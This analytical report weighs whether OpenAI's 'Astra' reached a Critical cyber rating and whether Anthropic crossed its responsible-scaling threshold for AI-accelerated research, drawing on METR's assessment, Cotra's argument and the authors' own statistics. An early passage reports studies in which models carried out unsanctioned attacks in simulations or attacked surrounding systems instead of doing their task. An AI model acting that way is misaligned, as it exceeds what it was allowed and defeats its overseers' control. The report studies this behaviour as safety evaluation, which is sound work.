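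Of the five checks, cybersecurity does best on known cases, because a working break-in proves the capability and the newer tests clearly separate Astra from weaker models. OpenAI also published its definition of Critical well before it tested Astra, but it had not published what test result would count as crossing that threshold. It built one of its main tests after the perfect score on ExploitBench had raised doubts.

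Different kinds of test show that Astra is much more capable than its predecessor, but their results conflict on whether it can defeat the best defences. Later events support OpenAI's concern about models rated High. They can't yet show whether the threshold between High and Critical is in the right place, because Astra is the only model above it.

There is still little independent assessment of Astra's hacking ability, and AISI's blog listed none as of 26 October. The blog does list a September study in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, Astra never tried, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases. Both studies measure Astra's behaviour rather than its hacking ability, but they show how much two competent testers' results can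 differ on the same model.

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's most important trials because it has withheld the product names and attack details. This is reasonable while people may still be using versions with the flaws. The software makers, to whom OpenAI reported its findings, can confirm that the flaws were real and new, but not that Astra found them without help. Once users have installed the fixes, OpenAI could give another team the old versions, the same Astra model and the same computing budget, without internet access. The team could then report how often Astra succeeds and whether it would call the result Critical.

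## AI research speed: a numerical threshold in dispute

OpenAI's cyber threshold was open to dispute because it relied on words like "many" and "hardened". Anthropic's threshold for AI research is numerical, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but in November 2026 well-informed people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it.

### What has to double

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, sets out two ways the company can cross the threshold. The first is to have models that could replace its whole research staff. The second, which is in dispute, is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

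Dramatic acceleration requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double two different rates. One is the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three model generations. Since the current pace has to be double both, only the faster one matters:

r = current pace / faster of the two baseline paces, and r must be at least 2

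Automated research, rather than more staff or computing, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

For the overall pace of AI progress to double, the pace of research has to more than double. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply a 27-fold gain in that year, which would have taken three years at the old pace.

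Anthropic's plans for a model that crosses this threshold include logging all critical development work, having AI search the logs for threats from staff or models, and pursuing ambitious projects to protect the model weights. The company must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and omits information a safety researcher would need. Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige the company to delay development, which it promises to do only in certain circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

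METR says that Anthropic's July models may have crossed "their early warning threshold". Anthropic's policy has no threshold with that name, although it suggests that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. METR probably means the twofold rule, because Anthropic intends that rule to catch the onset of runaway self-improvement. If METR meant a lower threshold, its finding would not imply that progress had doubled by July.

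### From the August report to the November declaration

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, said that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction, and that the company's best task-based tests had saturated.

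Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February. The new wording took effect only a week before the end of the period under review.

Anthropic's estimates then rose. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times, according to Zvi's newsletter, thezvi. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving in October and a separate review of the August risk report.

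Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zinner reported that Anthropic declared the threshold met later that month.

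### What METR saw and measured

METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, which included scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, headcounts, computing figures, internal surveys and spending on running AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them.

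METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that outsiders can't see. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

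Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, so the index is the part of the case that outsiders can examine most easily, though not necessarily the strongest. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other developers go faster would add to the risk METR was worried about.

Infobae lists several doubts that METR raised about its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further. NDTV adds that METR's team had some internal disagreements.

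### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic is using more compute than before, but its compute was also growing in the earlier period. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from using AI in research, though it considers this figure very uncertain too.

Other causes probably mattered more at the beginning. METR thinks they played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, a new data source or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. A single breakthrough should raise scores once, after which they should climb at the old rate.

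Suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 points last year. If a breakthrough added nine of those points in one month and the other 10 came at the usual pace, progress would already have returned to normal. If scores instead climbed steadily all year, whatever sped up the rise must still be having an effect.

Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the scores for unreleased models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three recent unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Their scores are useful evidence, but three models from a few months can't show that the faster pace will last.

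Other inputs could still explain much of the gain. If staff numbers kept growing faster than before, rather than jumping in a single hiring spree, they could keep progress faster. METR had the headcounts and considered this, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check how METR separated the causes.

However, even a successful version of this argument might not keep Anthropic below the threshold. The policy requires only that AI's contribution is plausibly substantial. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, then AI alone would have raised the pace to

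1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the baseline

If AI's share is half, the figure is 1.45. Both are well below 2, yet either share could reasonably count as substantial. A stricter rule could require AI to double the pace by itself. With an 80% share, the total speed-up would then have to be 2.25 times.

### The chance that progress has doubled

METR doesn't give a probability that the true speed-up exceeds 2, so the following calculation is ours. For simplicity, we treat the confidence interval as a range of probable values and assume that the logarithm of the speed-up follows a bell curve. Logarithms suit a ratio because doubling and halving it change its logarithm by the same amount.

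The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8 are 0.405 and 1.030. In a bell curve, the central 95% spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is

(1.030 − 0.405) / 3.92 ≈ 0.159

If we centre the curve on METR's estimate of 1.9, the threshold of 2 is 0.32 standard deviations above the centre, and the chance of exceeding it is about 37%. But the midpoint of the interval on a logarithmic scale is √(1.5 × 2.8), or about 2.05. If we centre the curve there instead, the chance is about 56%.

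On the index alone, the probability that progress has at least doubled is about a half, and a technical choice determines whether it is above or below a half. METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3 gives a similar result, since its logarithmic midpoint is 1.97.

The calculation covers only statistical uncertainty in the index. It assumes that the baseline, the index and the selection of models are right for Anthropic's rule, and changing any one of them can move the result from one side of 2 to the other.

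### Choices that move the answer

The table shows how the estimate of 1.9 changes under different choices. Only the figure for leaving out the newest internal models comes from a published estimate. The others are calculations, most of which use invented assumptions.

| Choice | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | None added | 1.9 |
| Leave out the newest unreleased models | The Haiku 5.5 card's estimate | About 1.7 |
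| Compare with the fastest earlier stretch | It was 20% faster than the average | 1.6 |
| Remove AI's help from the baseline | AI supplied a tenth of the earlier pace | 2.1 |
| Convert index points into underlying progress | Each point now takes 20% less progress | 1.5 |
| Measure the pace at the end of the year | The pace rose steadily from the old rate | 2.8 |

The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. METR's headline figure uses the rate before October 2025, but descriptions of that baseline vary. In METR's overall judgment, the baseline starts in March 2024, 19 months earlier. In its statement about two years of progress in one, which NDTV quotes, the baseline starts in October 2023. Cotra says the comparison is with the previous 12 months. If progress was uneven during those two years, these baselines give different ratios. None of them is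 necessarily the fastest stretch over three model generations, and a faster baseline would make the speed-up smaller.

The baseline could also be too fast. Programmers were already using AI in 2025, and if it sped up Anthropic's research, the baseline includes some of the effect the rule is supposed to detect. Correcting for that would require the same kind of estimate as the 80% figure, the least certain part of METR's assessment.

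Anthropic's example of doubling uses units of computing and algorithmic efficiency, not index points. A doubling on the index matches a doubling in those units only if every point on the scale requires the same proportional gain.

Including unreleased models is right in principle because the rule concerns how fast Anthropic is progressing, not how fast it releases products. But adding them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. If the uncertainty is unchanged, the curve centred on the estimate then gives a chance of exceeding 2 of about 37%, up from 15%.

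A fair chart also needs to use the same kind of date for every model. Suppose a company always releases a model three months after finishing its training. If researchers date the older models by release and the newest one by the end of training, a year's progress appears to take nine months, and the pace looks a third faster than it was.

The last row of the table points the other way, because a single figure for the whole year hides any acceleration within it. If the pace rose evenly from its old level in October 2025 and averaged 1.9 times that level, it would have reached 2.8 times the old level by October 2026. METR judges that the pace that October was about double the old level, so it evidently doesn't think the increase was that even. But if AI's contribution has been growing, the average for the year probably understates the current pace somewhat.

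### Cotra's case that the threshold was already crossed

Cotra had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version. She concluded from the public report that Anthropic's progress had been about twice as fast for a year, that AI was probably most of the reason it was still so fast, and that the company had therefore already crossed the threshold.

She also worked out how much AI must be helping the researchers themselves. If computing grows at its old pace, algorithmic progress has to be about two to three times as fast to double the total, as in the policy's own example. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model gives

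algorithmic progress = constant × √(labour × experiment computing)

With the same computing power, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the labour multiple currently needed may be about ten, though she calls this very uncertain. AI would then have to let researchers do ten days' work in one.

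This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to the Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

The match is less impressive than it looks. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. Cotra's figure depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with computing. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling algorithmic progress would take only 4.8 times as much labour. She also assumes that AI has roughly doubled progress and calculates what that would require, so her result can't be used to confirm that the doubling has happened.

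Her conclusion about the threshold depends on treating METR's "around twice" as a doubling and METR's baseline as close enough to the policy's, not on this calculation. Both judgments are reasonable, but the policy doesn't specify whether an estimate of 1.9 with a wide interval is enough.

Her wider argument is about the rule's last condition, that acceleration seems likely to continue. If better models speed up work on their successors, each improvement should arrive sooner than the last. METR saw no evidence of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. It calls further acceleration a "significant risk", which is weaker than calling it likely.

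### Anthropic's reading

McCandlish was more cautious than Cotra. He wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He also stressed METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. That finding matters for the other route across the threshold, in which models replace the entire research staff. It doesn't settle whether the pace of progress has doubled, because AI that only assists researchers could still double it.

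McCandlish's opinion carries special weight because he is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer. Under the policy, the officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret it and approves each risk report together with the chief executive. McCandlish, who found the speed-up hard to measure, was therefore one of the people who had to decide whether it was large enough to meet the threshold.

Anthropic had conflicting interests in the answer. NDTV reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. Warning that it might soon meet the threshold protects it from complaints that it hid a risk from investors, and rapid progress may also attract investors. But declaring that it had crossed one of its own danger thresholds could worry regulators and require expensive safeguards. An outsider therefore can't infer much from these interests.

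When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it relied on the part of the rule that lets it count expected progress as well as observed progress. This avoids an argument over whether the observed figure is 1.9 or 2.1. If the pace of progress has nearly doubled and is still rising, a company can reasonably expect it to double soon. But the policy doesn't specify how far ahead Anthropic may look. Almost any rising trend would meet the threshold if the forecast extended far enough, and a company that wanted to delay could look only a month ahead.

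### Low risk above the line

METR could judge without contradiction that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe and that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. The threshold is meant to give warning while there is still time to respond. It concerns how quickly capabilities are growing, while the risk also depends on what the models can already do and how well Anthropic controls them.

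The date of the crossing therefore matters. According to METR's account, it could have happened by mid-July. Cotra thought in early November that it had already happened, and Anthropic declared it later that month. If July is right, the declaration came about four months late, and at twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would have improved in that time as much as they used to in about eight months.

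### The five checks on the speed threshold

A known case is hard to find because no AI company is known to have previously doubled its pace through automation. But testers can use Anthropic's past as a negative control. They could split its record at many dates long before AI contributed much and calculate how often the index appears to speed up by 1.9 times. The October 2025 change is weak evidence of anything new if such changes are common, and much stronger evidence if they never occur.

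Anthropic had only partly fixed the threshold in advance. Before METR began, Anthropic had published the number, the idea of a baseline and the minimum of three model generations. It hadn't stated in the policy which index to use, which past period was the fastest, or how certain the estimate had to be. It had also reworded the threshold several times that year, most recently in July, when it knew its models were speeding up its research.

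Independent assessors largely agree about the size of the speed-up. Anthropic's last published estimate was 1.7 and METR's was 1.9, a difference METR attributes to newer models. People disagreed mainly about whether a speed-up of this size crosses the threshold. The agreement on size is encouraging for the measurement, but METR and Anthropic used the same index and largely the same data. A second team with full access and a different index would provide a better test.

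Different measures agree that AI is helping but disagree on how much. The index shows progress at 1.9 times the old pace, while staff reported a twelvefold gain in their own productivity. Both could be true, because in Cotra's model a large gain in labour produces a smaller gain in progress. But this means the staff reports can't show whether progress is above or below twice the old pace. Staff opinion can also shift easily depending on the question, as the follow-up to Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 showed earlier in the year.

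Later events should be more informative here than in biology, because every new model adds a measurement. In the example where the old pace was 10 points a year, a return to normal would add 10 points over the next year, a lasting doubling would add 20, and another doubling would add 40. Even if scores are noisy, a year of them should be enough to distinguish a gain of 10 points from a gain of 40. But if progress does accelerate further, Anthropic will have much less time to act on the result.

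### What the number settles

Including a number improved the argument because it lets Cotra and McCandlish at least identify the points in dispute, such as the baseline period and the index. With only the word "dramatic", they could have disagreed indefinitely without knowing whether they disagreed about Anthropic or about what the word means. This is a point in favour of the "not yet reached" reading, which needs a threshold with a definite meaning.

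But the threshold is more precise than the measurement. If the true speed-up is 1.9 and testers want to be 95% confident that it is below 2, they need to cut the standard deviation in our calculation to about a fifth of its current value. That takes about 26 times as much data, assuming the new data is independent and of the same quality. Anthropic can't wait for that data, since collecting it would mean training dozens more models at the pace it was trying to assess.

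A threshold stated as a number therefore also needs a rule for uncertain results. The same estimate supports different verdicts under different rules:

| Rule for declaring a crossing | Result for METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| The whole confidence interval is above 2 | Not crossed, because the interval starts at 1.5 |
| The best estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed, at 1.9 |
| A crossing is more likely than not | Unclear, at 37% to 56% |
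| A crossing can't be ruled out | Treat as crossed, because the interval reaches 2.8 |

The last rule is the most sensible for an early warning, because waiting for certainty defeats the purpose. It would produce some false alarms, so Anthropic would sometimes pay for security and monitoring before it needed them. The company could limit that cost by adding the cheaper safeguards when it can no longer rule out a doubling, and the most expensive ones only when a doubling is more likely than not. Anthropic would have to publish the index, the baseline and both rules before training the next model.
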